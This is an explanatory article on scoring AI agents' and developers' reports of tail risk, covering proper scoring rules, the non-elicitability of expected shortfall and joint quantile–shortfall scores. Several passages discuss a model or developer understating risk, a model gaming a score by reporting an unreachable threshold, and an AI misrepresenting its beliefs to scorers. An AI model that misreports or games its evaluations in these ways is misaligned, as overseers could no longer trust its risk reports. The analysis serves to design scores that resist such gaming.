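# Scoring AI systems' reports of tail risk so that honest reports score best

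## Reports of rare harm and how they are scored

Tail risk is the chance and size of losses far worse than usual. For an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks such as writing code or placing orders with little supervision, this risk comes from the few runs that end in a deleted database or a large mistaken payment. Someone can ask the agent, or the company that built it, how big the risk is and later compare the answer with what happened. A scoring rule is a formula that grades a reported probability or distribution against the outcome. Some plausible formulas give their best grades to reports that understate the risk, but a proper scoring rule gives the best expected grade to a reporter who states its true belief.

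The idea began with weather forecasts. In 1950, Brier looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", and in 1956 McCarthy stated the general condition for such a score (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*).

### Three numbers for one week

Suppose an agent works for a week, and we measure losses in, say, thousands of dollars. The agent causes no loss with probability 0.94, a loss of 10 with probability 0.05, and a loss of 1,000 with probability 0.01. The mean loss is 0.05 × 10 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.5.

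The simplest thing the agent can report is the probability of a failure, which requires someone to define failure first: the probability of any loss is 0.06, and of the severe loss 0.01. It can also report a quantile, which finance calls value at risk: the loss that the week will not exceed with a stated probability, say 95 per cent. Weeks without loss make up only 94 per cent of the total, while weeks with a loss of 10 or less make up 99 per cent, so the 95 per cent quantile is 10. Or the agent can report the expected shortfall, also known as conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases. That worst 5 per cent consists of the 1 per cent of weeks that cost 1,000 and another 4 per cent that cost 10:

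$$\frac{0.01 \times 1{,}000 + 0.04 \times 10}{0.05} = 208.$$

Expected shortfall is often described as the average loss given that the loss reaches the quantile. Ziegel (2017), in *Higher order elicitability*, gives that version only for continuous distributions; the general definition averages all the quantiles in the tail. The difference matters when many weeks share the same loss, as they do here. Losses of 10 or more occur in 6 per cent of weeks, and their average is 10.5 / 0.06 = 175, because the common description includes some weeks with smaller losses that the worst 5 per cent leaves out.

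A buyer or a regulator might want the expected shortfall, 208 in this example, because it reflects how large the losses beyond the quantile are. The quantile doesn't, which Ziegel lists among the standard criticisms of value at risk. If the severe loss rises from 1,000 to 100,000, the quantile stays at 10, while the expected shortfall rises to 20,008. The mean also rises, but it mixes the disaster with the ordinary weeks. An agent that lost exactly 10.5 every week would have the same mean as the agent in the original example, and a firm could budget for that loss.

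The other criticism is that adding quantiles can understate the combined risk. Take a company that runs six such agents with independent losses. Each has a quantile of 10, so the sum is 60. But the chance that at least one of them causes a loss of 1,000 is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 5.9 per cent. That is more than 5 per cent, so the quantile of the total is 1,000. By contrast, the expected shortfall of the total can never exceed the sum of the separate expected shortfalls, here 1,248, whether or not the losses are independent. An insurer or regulator who collects reports of expected shortfall from many deployments can therefore add them to get an upper bound for the total.

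Work on insuring AI agents already uses tail averages. In its simulations, *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) rates a session by a weighted mixture of the average risk of the agent's actions and the CVaR of those risks, so one dangerous command among hundreds of harmless ones counts for more than it would in a plain average. The paper also notes that early AI-agent insurance has few claims to learn from, as cyber insurance once did. This lack of data makes an estimate of tail risk more useful but also harder to trust.

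### Scoring a probability

Let $y$ be 1 if the failure happens and 0 if it does not, and let $p$ be the reported probability of failure. Two scores dominate the literature. Lower is better in both:

$$\text{Brier score: } (p-y)^2 \qquad \text{log score: } -y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p).$$

The log score is simply minus the logarithm of the probability that the reporter gave to what in fact happened. To see that the Brier score is proper, write $q$ for the true probability and take the expected score:

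$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}(p-Y)^2 &= q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2\\ &= (p-q)^2+q(1-q).\end{aligned}$$

The report affects only the term $(p-q)^2$, which is zero when $p=q$ and positive otherwise. This term is the divergence, the expected penalty added by reporting one probability when another is true. For the chance of any loss in the example week, a truthful report of 0.06 has an expected score of 0.0564, while a report of zero has 0.0600. The truthful report does better by only a small margin, which shrinks with the square of the probability, so very rare failures are awkward to score. Under the log score, a reporter who gives a failure probability zero and then sees it happen receives an infinite penalty, compared with a Brier score of 1.

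Replacing the squared error with the absolute error $|p-y|$ is enough to lose properness. The expected absolute error is $q+p(1-2q)$, which rises with $p$ whenever $q$ is below one half, so the best report for any such risk is zero. On the example week, the honest report of 0.06 has an expected absolute error of 0.1128, compared with 0.06 for a report of zero.

The general definition covers reports of entire distributions. Write $S(P,Q)$ for the expected score of a reporter who states the distribution $P$ when outcomes follow $Q$. In Waghmare and Ziegel's formulation a rule is proper if

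$$S(Q,Q)\le S(P,Q)\quad\text{for all } P \text{ and } Q,$$

and strictly proper if equality holds only when $P=Q$. The Brier and log scores are both strictly proper.

### What a score does to the reporter

The inequality describes only expected scores. Why a reporter would act on them depends on who is reporting and how the score is used. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) lists three uses for the same mathematics: an incentive for a forecaster, a measure of a probabilistic estimator, and a loss function in machine learning. Risk reports about AI systems arise in roughly these three settings.

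A developer can train the model on its score. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a language model answer questions and state its confidence, and rewarded it for correctness minus a Brier penalty on the confidence. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had an agent produce something closer to a failure report. At every step of a multi-step task, such as shopping on a simulated website, the agent stated the chance that the whole attempt would succeed. Hathidara then used a proper score to compare each statement with the eventual result. "Incentive" here means optimisation pressure. The training algorithm samples several attempts at a task, compares their rewards, and makes the better-rewarded outputs more likely. The model need not want a good score or know the scoring rule. A proper score ensures that honest reports score best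 in expectation, but training may not reach that optimum.

In other cases an evaluator grades the model without using the scores to change it. For example, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked three models for the probability that an agent built on the same model would complete a software task. They asked before, during and after the work on 100 tasks, then computed Brier scores and other measures. A proper rule is still needed to compare models fairly, because under absolute error a model that denied every small risk would rank above an honest one. But Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two proper rules can rank a pair of imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. And if a company uses the grades to choose which model to develop further, that choice reintroduces some optimisation pressure.

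Developers also report on their own models. California's Senate Bill 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. The law defines catastrophic risk by the size of the harm, as a material contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. It does not require developers to report a probability. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to disclose their evidence while empowering government to check it, and notes that New York and Illinois have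 followed with similar frameworks.

A developer has incentives in the everyday sense, since it has products to sell and regulators to satisfy, and it knows how its report will be used. Scoring theory can be applied to such a reporter, but only with stronger assumptions. The standard argument assumes a risk-neutral reporter, one who cares only about the average payment. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) shows that a reporter who also dislikes variation in its payments may do better by reporting something other than what it believes. A designer who knows the reporter's utility function can correct for this by transforming the payments, but that requires detailed knowledge of the company. The same paper adds that a proper score may pay too little to cover the cost of finding out the truth. A developer has a further reason to misreport if its reports also decide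 whether its product gets approval. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) analyses this case, in which the reporter is rewarded for the same number through both the score and the approval decision.

Developers' actual risk reports are not yet precise enough for a formula to score. In early 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rated the overall risk of AI models inside powerful organisations manipulating decisions or planting security flaws as "Very low but not negligible". By August the company had raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", as Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. No outcome short of disaster would be clear evidence for or against either rating. Outsiders can, however, examine the reasoning. METR (2026), an organisation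 that evaluates AI models, did so for the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In its updated review, METR objected that the argument overlooked a large speed-up of AI research before full automation, and cited its own findings on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from surveys like those Anthropic had used. Senate Bill 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. This may deter lying, but it does little to distinguish a careful rating of "low" from a careless one.

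Training pressure and strategic interest could also become hard to tell apart. *Honest Reporting in Scored Oversight* (2026) treats the AI system itself as an agent that might benefit from misrepresenting its private beliefs, much as economists treat a company.

### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If an agent is calibrated, about 6 per cent of the weeks to which it assigns a 6 per cent chance of loss should bring one. Calibration is a property of an agent's track record, unlike properness, which is a property of a scoring formula. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. Damani and colleagues compute it by sorting reports into ten bins by stated confidence, then averaging the gaps between each bin's average confidence and its actual success rate, weighted by the number of reports in the bin. These gaps can be large.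 When Kaddour and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro review finished patches, its average stated chance of success was 77 per cent, but 22 per cent of the tasks had succeeded.

A calibrated reporter can still be of little use. Suppose the risk of loss is 1 per cent in half the weeks and 11 per cent in the other half, which averages to 6 per cent. An agent that reports 6 per cent every week is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that recognises the two kinds of week and reports 1 or 11 per cent accordingly. Only the second has discrimination, the ability to give higher failure probabilities to the cases that fail. Its expected Brier score is 0.0539, against 0.0564 for the constant report, and lower is better. Expected calibration error does not distinguish the two agents, because both are perfectly calibrated.

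### Scoring a single number

A full distribution gives the failure probability, the quantile and the expected shortfall, and a strictly proper scoring rule can score it. People often ask for a single figure instead, because a decision, a market or a reporting requirement requires one. A scoring function is a formula that grades a reported number against an outcome, and it has to suit the kind of number requested.

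*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) uses a simulation to show that a well-informed forecaster can lose when the scoring rule doesn't match the quantity she reports. Three forecasters predict a volatile asset price 100,000 times. A statistician knows the process that generates the prices and reports the true conditional mean. An optimist always says 5, and a pessimist always says 0.05. The statistician wins easily on squared error, but the pessimist comes out slightly ahead on absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, and the optimist wins on error relative to the forecast. The statistician loses on absolute error because the median minimizes its expected value, and she reported the mean.

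The same problem arises with the agent's week. If the agent is asked for "the expected loss" but graded by absolute error, its best answer is the median, which is zero. Under squared error, its best answer is the mean, 10.5. For the 95 per cent quantile, a suitable scoring function gives a penalty of 0.95 for each unit by which the loss exceeds the report $x$, and 0.05 for each unit by which it falls short. The expected penalty is then 9.975 at $x=0$, 9.875 at $x=10$ and 17.795 at $x=208$, and its minimum is at 10, the true quantile.

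Gneiting calls a scoring function consistent for a quantity if, for every distribution in the class under study, reporting the quantity's true value gives the best expected score. The function is strictly consistent if only the true value does so. A quantity is elicitable if it has a strictly consistent scoring function, as the mean and quantiles do. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, extend the term to quantities reported together. Two quantities are jointly elicitable if a strictly consistent function exists for the pair, even if one of them has none of its own. For example, expected shortfall can't be elicited alone, but it can be elicited together with the quantile where its tail begins.

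## Why expected shortfall cannot be scored on its own

No scoring function makes the true expected shortfall the single best report under every loss distribution. The proof uses the fact that a report that is best under each of two loss distributions is also best under any mixture of them. This property goes back to Kent Osband's 1985 doctoral thesis.

A mixture is a lottery between distributions. A coin, possibly biased, decides whether the loss comes from distribution $F$ or from distribution $G$. Let $\lambda$ be the probability of $G$, and call the mixture $H$. Suppose that the quantity of interest has the same true value $t$ under $F$ and under $G$, and that $S$ is a strictly consistent scoring function for it. Then for any other report $x$,

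$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}_H S(t,Y) &= (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_F S(t,Y)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_G S(t,Y)\\ &< (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_F S(x,Y)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_G S(x,Y)=\mathbb{E}_H S(x,Y).\end{aligned}$$

The equalities hold because an expected score is an average over outcomes, so tossing the coin averages the two expected scores. The inequality holds because $t$ has a better expected score than $x$ under both $F$ and $G$. So $t$ is the only best report under the mixture and, by strict consistency, it is the mixture's true value. If two distributions have the same value of an elicitable quantity, any mixture of them therefore has that value too. Mathematicians call this property convex level sets.

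The mean has the property. For example, a lottery between two agents that each lose 10 on average also loses 10 on average. The variance, which Brehmer and Strokorb give as a simple example of a non-elicitable quantity, does not have it. A certain loss of 0 and a certain loss of 10 both have zero variance, but a fair coin toss between them has a variance of 25. *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* (Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting, 2015) credits the result that expected shortfall is not elicitable to Weber in 2006 and to Gneiting's work on point forecasts.

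### Two agents and a coin

Take the agent from the example week, whose expected shortfall of 208 comes mostly from a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000. Compare it with a steady agent that loses exactly 208 every week, and so also has an expected shortfall of 208. Now suppose that a fair coin decides which of them runs next week. The worst 5 per cent of cases then consists of the 0.5 per cent that cost 1,000 and another 4.5 per cent that cost 208:

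$$\frac{0.005\times 1{,}000+0.045\times 208}{0.05}=287.2.$$

A strictly consistent score would have to favour 208 over 287.2 for both the example agent and the steady agent. By the argument above, it would then also favour 208 for the coin toss, even though the true value there is 287.2. So such a score cannot exist. The same problem arises without a physical coin when a reporter gives even odds to two accounts of how an agent behaves, because its belief is the same kind of mixture.

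In an equal mix of the two agents, each agent's worst 5 per cent of cases together make up 5 per cent of the mix and cost 208 on average. But they include cases that cost only 10, which are 2 per cent of the mix, while many of the steady agent's weeks, at 208 each, fall outside. Replacing those 10s with 208s adds 0.02 × 198 / 0.05 = 79.2, which is the extra amount. Mixing can never lower expected shortfall below the average of the separate values, and it leaves that average unchanged if the distributions share a 95 per cent quantile, the point where the tail begins. The difficulty in scoring expected shortfall comes from not knowing this quantile, which here is 10 for one agent and 208 for the other.

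The proof doesn't depend on the steady agent, which is a strange one. An agent that loses 1,000 with probability 0.0104, and otherwise nothing, also has an expected shortfall of 208. An equal mixture of this agent and the example agent has an expected shortfall of 209. The difference is small, but any difference rules out a strictly consistent score. Gneiting notes that the same construction works with smooth distributions, so the problem isn't limited to losses that come in a few fixed sizes.

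The proof does require a sufficiently varied set of possible beliefs. *Elicitability and identifiability of tail risk measures* (Fissler, Liu and colleagues, 2024) therefore limits the negative result to "sufficiently rich" classes of distributions. If everyone knew that losses followed an exponential distribution, the expected shortfall would always be $1+\ln 20$, or about 4.0, times the mean. An evaluator could then divide the report by that factor and grade the result by squared error against the loss. This works because any one-to-one transformation of an elicitable quantity is also elicitable, a principle that Gneiting likewise traces to Osband. But a reporter who believes the example week's distribution would do best under this score by reporting about 42, four times the mean loss of 10.5, even though the expected shortfall is 208. The score would reward agreement with the evaluator's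 assumption about the shape of the tail, which is what is most in doubt for a new kind of AI agent.

### Failures that either happen or do not

The result does not affect reports of a failure probability. If $Y$ is 1 when the failure happens and 0 otherwise, the probability of failure is the mean of $Y$, and the Brier score is squared error for that mean. If a coin flip chooses between two agents that each fail with probability 0.01, the probability of failure is still 0.01.

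For such a yes/no failure, expected shortfall depends only on the failure probability $q$. If $q$ is at most 0.05, the worst 5 per cent of cases includes all the failures, and the rest of that 5 per cent is zeros. The expected shortfall is therefore $q/0.05$, or 0.2 for a failure with probability 0.01. If $q$ is above 0.05, the worst 5 per cent consists entirely of failures, so the expected shortfall is 1 whether the agent fails in 6 per cent of cases or in 60.

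An evaluator can score this version of expected shortfall by itself. Let the report $x$ lie between 0 and 1, and use the score $(0.05x-y)^2$. Its expected value is

$$(0.05x-q)^2+q(1-q),$$

which is smallest at $x=q/0.05$ for the rarer failures and at $x=1$ for all the others. The same applies if every failure has one known cost, after multiplying by that cost. However, the report then contains nothing that a plain probability would not, and above 5 per cent it contains less. For a safety evaluation that counts only whether an agent deleted a database, asking for the probability is the better choice. Expected shortfall becomes useful, and impossible to score alone, once failures can differ in size.

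### Losses above a fixed threshold

An evaluator who cares about size can fix a threshold in advance and ask how large the loss is on average when it reaches that threshold. Senate Bill 53 draws lines of this kind in its definition of catastrophic risk. With a threshold $c$, a suitable score is

$$S(x,y)=\begin{cases}(x-y)^2 & \text{if } y\ge c,\\ 0 & \text{if } y<c.\end{cases}$$

This follows from a general theorem of Gneiting's. If an evaluator multiplies a strictly consistent score by a weight that depends only on the outcome, the resulting score is strictly consistent for the same quantity in the distribution reweighted by that weight. The weight is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it, so the mean of the reweighted distribution is the average loss above the threshold. Mixing distributions that share this average doesn't change it, because the threshold is fixed. For example, if two agents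 both lose 1,000 on average when their losses exceed the threshold, any lottery between them has the same average loss above it.

The drawback is that in most weeks the report doesn't affect the score. With a threshold of 100, the example agent's true answer is 1,000, but its score depends on its report in only 1 week in 100. The chance that a 52-week year passes without such a week is 0.99⁵², or about 59 per cent. The answer also leaves out how often losses reach the threshold, so an agent that loses 1,000 once in 10,000 weeks would give the same answer. The evaluator has to ask for that probability too, which is separately elicitable.

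One can also combine frequency and size in the expected excess, the mean of $\max(L-c,0)$, where $L$ is the loss. In the example it is 0.01 × 900 = 9 for a threshold of 100. This is an ordinary mean, so squared error against the actual excess will do, and quiet weeks now count as evidence. Expected shortfall is closely related to it. With $v$ for the 95 per cent quantile,

$$\text{expected shortfall}=v+\frac{\mathbb{E}\max(L-v,0)}{0.05},$$

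which in the example is 10 + 9.9 / 0.05 = 208. If the evaluator already knew the quantile, expected shortfall would be a mean in disguise.

Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2013), in *What is the best risk measure in practice?*, build a two-step method on this idea, which they call conditional elicitability. A forecaster first estimates the quantile using a scoring function for quantiles, then treats that estimate as fixed and forecasts the mean loss beyond it. Their proof covers continuous distributions. When the loss equals the quantile in many weeks, as in the example, the formula with the expected excess is safer. They also warn that judging the two steps separately may not select the best forecasting model.

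### A reporter that sets its own threshold

The fixed-threshold score stops working if the agent can choose the threshold. Suppose the agent reports both a threshold $v$ and a tail average $x$, and its penalty is $(x-y)^2$ when the loss $y$ reaches $v$ and zero otherwise. If it reports the true quantile, 10, and the true average loss from there upwards, 175, its expected penalty is about 8,168, because the possible losses of 10 and 1,000 are both far from 175. If it reports a threshold of 1,001 instead, no loss reaches the threshold, so the penalty is zero whatever tail average it reports. Training on this score would push a model towards reporting thresholds that no loss can reach.

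Adding the quantile score from the previous section penalizes an inflated threshold, but not enough to make honest reports score best. The expected quantile penalty is 49.5 at a threshold of 1,001 and 9.9 at the true quantile, a difference far too small to offset the 8,168 reduction in the tail penalty. Giving the quantile score more weight doesn't help, because the agent can instead report a threshold of 10.01 and a tail average of 1,000. That threshold is just high enough to exclude the weeks that cost 10, so the tail penalty is zero, and the expected quantile penalty rises by only 0.0004. For any weight the evaluator chooses, the agent can move the threshold close enough to 10 to make the added penalty negligible. The two numbers need a score that links them more closely than a simple sum does. *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (Fissler and Ziegel, 2015) proves that such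 a score exists.

### Expectiles

Another way out is to ask for a different number that is elicitable alone and still responds to severe losses. The main candidate is the expectile, which relates to the mean as a quantile relates to the median. The 95 per cent expectile is the number $e$ that solves

$$0.95\,\mathbb{E}\max(L-e,0)=0.05\,\mathbb{E}\max(e-L,0).$$

If a company set aside $e$ each week to cover losses, its average unused reserve would be 19 times its average uncovered loss. Squared error weighted by 0.95 when the loss exceeds the report and by 0.05 when it falls short is strictly consistent for $e$ if the variance is finite. Expectiles also pass the mixture test. For a fixed $e$, the unused reserve and the uncovered loss are both averaged over outcomes, so if the 19-to-1 ratio holds for two distributions, it holds for their mixture. *Relative Bound and Asymptotic Comparison of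 Expectile with Respect to Expected Shortfall* (2019) describes this as invariance under randomisation, which expected shortfall lacks.

Expectiles have a further advantage over quantiles because they are coherent at levels of 50 per cent or more. A coherent risk measure never rates combined risks above the sum of their separate ratings, scales with the size of the losses, rises when losses rise, and shifts by any fixed sum added to the loss. Ziegel proved in *Coherence and elicitability* (2013) that no other coherent measure that depends only on the loss distribution is elicitable.

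The table compares the candidates on the example week and two variations. The first variation raises the severe loss to 100,000. The second keeps the original losses but lets the agent earn 100 in each week that originally had no loss. Median shortfall, the other proposed substitute, is the median loss within the worst 5 per cent of cases.

| Quantity | Example week | Severe loss of 100,000 | Quiet weeks earn 100 | Elicitable alone |
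|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.5 | 1,000.5 | −83.5 | Yes |
| 95 per cent quantile | 10 | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| Median shortfall | 10 | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| 95 per cent expectile | 161.4 | 16,102 | 81.8 | Yes |
| Expected shortfall | 208 | 20,008 | 208 | No |

The expectile responds to the larger disaster almost as strongly as expected shortfall does, but it also falls by half when the quiet weeks become profitable, even though the bad weeks are unchanged. That may be tolerable when setting a bank's capital, but when an agent can destroy a customer's data, it makes a profitable product look safer than an unprofitable one with the same accidents.

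The expectile of 161.4 is also hard to interpret because, unlike the expected shortfall of 208, it is not the average of an identifiable set of cases. Comparing expectiles with quantiles can mislead. *Estimation risk in conditional expectiles* (2026) describes expectiles as always below both the quantile and the expected shortfall at the same level, but in the example the expectile is far above the quantile. *Expectile-based hydrological modelling for uncertainty estimation* (2022) notes that extreme expectiles exceed extreme quantiles when tails are very heavy, and cites advice against comparing the two at the same level.

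Emmer and colleagues raise a different objection to expectiles, about losses that always rise and fall together. Suppose one insurer covers the first 10 of the example agent's weekly loss and another covers the rest. This split spreads no risk, since the second insurer pays only in weeks when the first has paid in full. The expected shortfalls of the two shares, 10 and 198, add up to 208, the expected shortfall of the whole loss. Their expectiles, 5.5 and 159.4, add up to 164.9, while the expectile of the whole loss is 161.4. Anyone comparing the expectiles would see a small benefit from diversification that does not exist. Emmer and colleagues conclude that there is not enough evidence to justify replacing expected shortfall with expectiles in all applications.

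### Median shortfall

*A Theory for Measures of Tail Risk* (Liu and Wang, 2020) largely rules out an elicitable alternative that, unlike the expectile, depends only on the tail. Among measures determined entirely by the losses beyond some quantile, and under mild conditions on scaling and continuity, only quantiles are elicitable. The only coherent measure of this kind that is elicitable is the largest possible loss, and only under a looser definition of elicitability that accepts the smallest of several equally good reports. The looser definition is needed because a score that only penalises losses above the report gives the same result for the true maximum and any higher number.

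Median shortfall can be scored on its own because it is a quantile. It is the median of the worst 5 per cent of losses, which is the 97.5 per cent quantile, so the usual quantile score applies at that level. Kou and Peng (2016), in *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk*, recommend it over expected shortfall for setting bank capital. They show that only the mean and the quantiles are elicitable and also satisfy a set of economic axioms, one of which requires, in effect, that the risks of losses that rise and fall together add up.

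They also value the robustness of median shortfall. A small change in the data or the assumed model has little effect on a quantile, whereas a single extreme loss can greatly change an estimate of expected shortfall. This is a real advantage when AI agents have so few recorded losses so far. But Emmer and colleagues point out that very large losses in finance and insurance are real outcomes of the process, not measurement errors, and a measure that ignores them is stable for the wrong reason. In the example week, four-fifths of the worst 5 per cent of cases have a loss of 10, so the median shortfall is 10 and the loss of 1,000 does not affect it. Because median shortfall is a quantile, it also has the problem with combined risks that the six independent agents illustrated earlier.

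Kou and Peng accept that median shortfall does not measure losses beyond the 97.5 per cent quantile, but reply that expected shortfall can also fail to reveal a disaster. In their example, a loss becomes larger and rarer at the same time, so the tail average stays fixed. Similarly, if the loss of 1,000 in 1 week in 100 became a loss of 100,000 in 1 week in 10,100, expected shortfall here would still be 208. This is a good reason not to rely on any single number, but median shortfall has the more serious flaw. Expected shortfall stays the same only if the disaster becomes rarer as it grows, while median shortfall stays at 10 however large the disaster becomes at its original frequency. Choosing a higher level only moves the cut-off. At 99 per cent, median shortfall is the 99.5 per cent quantile, which is 1,000 with the original loss, but it would still miss any disaster that happens less than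 once in 200 weeks.

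## Scoring the quantile and expected shortfall together

With a joint score, the reporter supplies the 95 per cent quantile, so the evaluator doesn't have to know it in advance. This works because expected shortfall is the lowest value of a certain expected penalty, and only the true quantile achieves that value.

### Expected shortfall as a minimum

Imagine that a company puts aside a reserve $v$ at the start of each week. If the loss $y$ turns out to be larger, the company has to find the difference in a hurry, at a price of 20 for every 1 it is short (20 is 1/0.05). Its total cost for the week is

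$$a(v,y)=v+\frac{\max(y-v,0)}{0.05}.$$

Putting aside one more dollar costs 1, and it saves 20 if the loss exceeds the reserve. That is worth doing as long as the chance of such a loss is above 5 per cent, so the cheapest reserve is the 95 per cent quantile. Write $A(v)$ for the expected cost. In the example week, where the agent loses 10 with probability 0.05 and 1,000 with probability 0.01, $A(v)$ is 210 with no reserve, 208 with a reserve of 10, 280 with 100 and 1,000 with 1,000. The lowest of these, 208, is the expected shortfall. The same holds for any loss with a finite mean:

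$$\text{expected shortfall}=\min_v\left\{v+\frac{\mathbb{E}\max(Y-v,0)}{0.05}\right\}.$$

Rockafellar and Uryasev published this formula in 2000 as a tool for choosing investment portfolios.

After each week the evaluator can compute $a(v,y)$ from the reported quantile and the actual loss. Grading the reported shortfall $e$ by its squared distance from $a(v,y)$ fails in the same way as the scores with a self-chosen threshold. If an agent reports a quantile of 1,001, $a(v,y)$ is exactly 1,001 every week, so by also reporting a shortfall of 1,001 the agent gets an error of zero every time. A working score has to favour a low expected value of $a(v,y)$ as well as an accurate report of it.

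### The joint score

One score that does both is

$$S(v,e,y)=\frac{1}{e}\left[v+\frac{\max(y-v,0)}{0.05}\right]+\ln e,\qquad e>0.$$

Its expected value is $A(v)/e+\ln e$. Let $s$ be the true expected shortfall and let $r=s/e$ be the ratio of the true figure to the reported one. The true pair has an expected score of $1+\ln s$, and any other report exceeds this by

$$\frac{A(v)-s}{e}+(r-\ln r-1).$$

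The first term is never negative, because $s$ is the minimum of $A$, and it is zero only if $v$ is the quantile. The second is never negative either, because $\ln r$ is at most $r-1$, and it is zero only if $r=1$. The true pair is therefore the single best report, provided the quantile is unique and the expected shortfall is positive and finite.

The coin toss between the example agent and the steady agent, which ruled out any score for expected shortfall alone, doesn't rule out one for the quantile and expected shortfall together. The two agents have different true pairs, (10, 208) and (208, 208), so the mixture doesn't have to share a best report with them. The best report for the mixture is its own true pair, (208, 287.2).

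The table gives the scores of five reports on the example week. Lower is better.

| Report (quantile, shortfall) | Loss of 0 | Loss of 10 | Loss of 1,000 | Expected score | Excess over honest report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 208), honest | 5.39 | 5.39 | 100.58 | 6.34 | 0 |
| (10, 50) | 4.11 | 4.11 | 400.11 | 8.07 | 1.73 |
| (10, 1,000) | 6.92 | 6.92 | 26.72 | 7.12 | 0.78 |
| (0, 210) | 5.35 | 6.30 | 100.59 | 6.35 | 0.01 |
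| (1,001, 1,001) | 7.91 | 7.91 | 7.91 | 7.91 | 1.57 |

The last report, which had no error under the squared distance, now scores worse than the honest one. The other trick from the previous section, a threshold of 10.01 with a tail average of 1,000, also scores worse. Its expected score is 7.12, almost the same as the score for (10, 1,000).

When the quantile is right, the excess depends only on the ratio $r$. Reporting half the true shortfall gives an average excess of 0.31, while reporting double gives 0.19. Reporting a tenth gives 6.70, while reporting ten times gives 1.40. Under-reporting is penalised more because the score divides the week's cost by $e$, so a small $e$ magnifies the cost of a disaster, whereas a large $e$ adds only its own logarithm to the score. This asymmetry is desirable when the concern is that a developer or a model will play down its risks.

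The average scores don't show how rarely the agent that reports 50 is penalized. In 99 weeks out of 100, it scores about 1.3 points better than the honest agent, and in the remaining week it scores about 300 points worse. More than half of all years contain no such week, and in those years the agent that understates the risk gets the better score. Statistical tests on the average scores have to allow for this.

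If the only possible failure has a single known size and happens in fewer than 5 per cent of weeks, the quantile is zero and only the expected shortfall remains to be estimated. The joint score then becomes a score for the failure probability with the same penalty, $r-\ln r-1$, where $r$ is now the true probability divided by the reported one.

### When the quantile is wrong

For any reported quantile $v$, right or wrong, the best shortfall to report is $e=A(v)$, which minimizes the expected score $A(v)/e+\ln e$ and is never below the true expected shortfall. The best shortfall report is 210 for a reported quantile of zero, 280 for a quantile of 100, and 1,000 for a quantile of 1,000. An error in the quantile in either direction therefore raises the best shortfall report, so a developer can't use a distorted quantile to make an understated shortfall score well.

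Moving the quantile closer to the truth from either side always improves the expected score. Fissler and colleagues prove this in their 2024 paper on tail risk measures, whether the reporter keeps the shortfall fixed or adjusts it each time. But the improvement can be tiny. The report (0, 210) has an expected score only 0.01 worse than the truth, because the agent makes a loss in 6 per cent of weeks, which is close to the 5 per cent that defines the tail. In such cases the score gives the reporter little incentive to correct the quantile, though the resulting error in the shortfall is also small.

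If the agent lost 10 in 4 per cent of weeks instead of 5 per cent, exactly 95 per cent of weeks would have no loss, and every number from 0 to 10 would be a valid 95 per cent quantile. $A(v)$ is 208 for all of them. Any of these quantiles would then score best, but only with a shortfall of 208. Fissler and Ziegel assume a unique quantile for this reason. They note that continuous loss distributions, the usual case in finance, normally have one. An AI agent that does no damage in most weeks has many losses of exactly zero, so its loss distribution is not continuous. An evaluator should therefore treat the quantile as an interval when more than one value is valid.

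### The Fissler–Ziegel family

The score above is one member of a large family. Nolde and Ziegel (2016), in *Elicitability and backtesting*, state the family for losses with the bad tail on the upper side. Up to scaling, its members have the form

$$\begin{aligned}S(v,e,y)={}&0.05\,G(v)+\max(G(y)-G(v),0)\\&+H(e)+h(e)\,[a(v,y)-e],\end{aligned}$$

where $h$ is the slope of $H$. The evaluator chooses the functions $G$ and $H$. The first line is a score for the quantile alone, and with $G(v)=v$ it is the usual quantile score plus a term that the report cannot affect. The second line grades the shortfall, using the reported quantile to do so. Setting $G=0$ and $H(e)=\ln e$ gives the score of the previous pages minus 1.

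The true pair is the only best report if $G$ never decreases, $H$ is strictly increasing and strictly concave (its slope keeps falling), the loss has a finite mean, $G(Y)$ has a finite expectation and the quantile is unique. For a given $v$, the expected value of the second line is the height, at the point $A(v)$, of the tangent to $H$ at $e$. Because $H$ is strictly concave, the tangent lies above the curve everywhere except at $e$, so the reporter does best by choosing $e=A(v)$, which lowers the expected value to $H(A(v))$. Because $H$ is increasing, that value is lowest when $A(v)$ is lowest, which happens at the true quantile.

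Frongillo and Kash (2018) prove a general version of this argument in *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties*. If a quantity is the lowest achievable expected penalty in some problem, an evaluator can elicit it together with the choice that achieves it. The variance is another example because it is the lowest expected squared error, which reporting the mean achieves.

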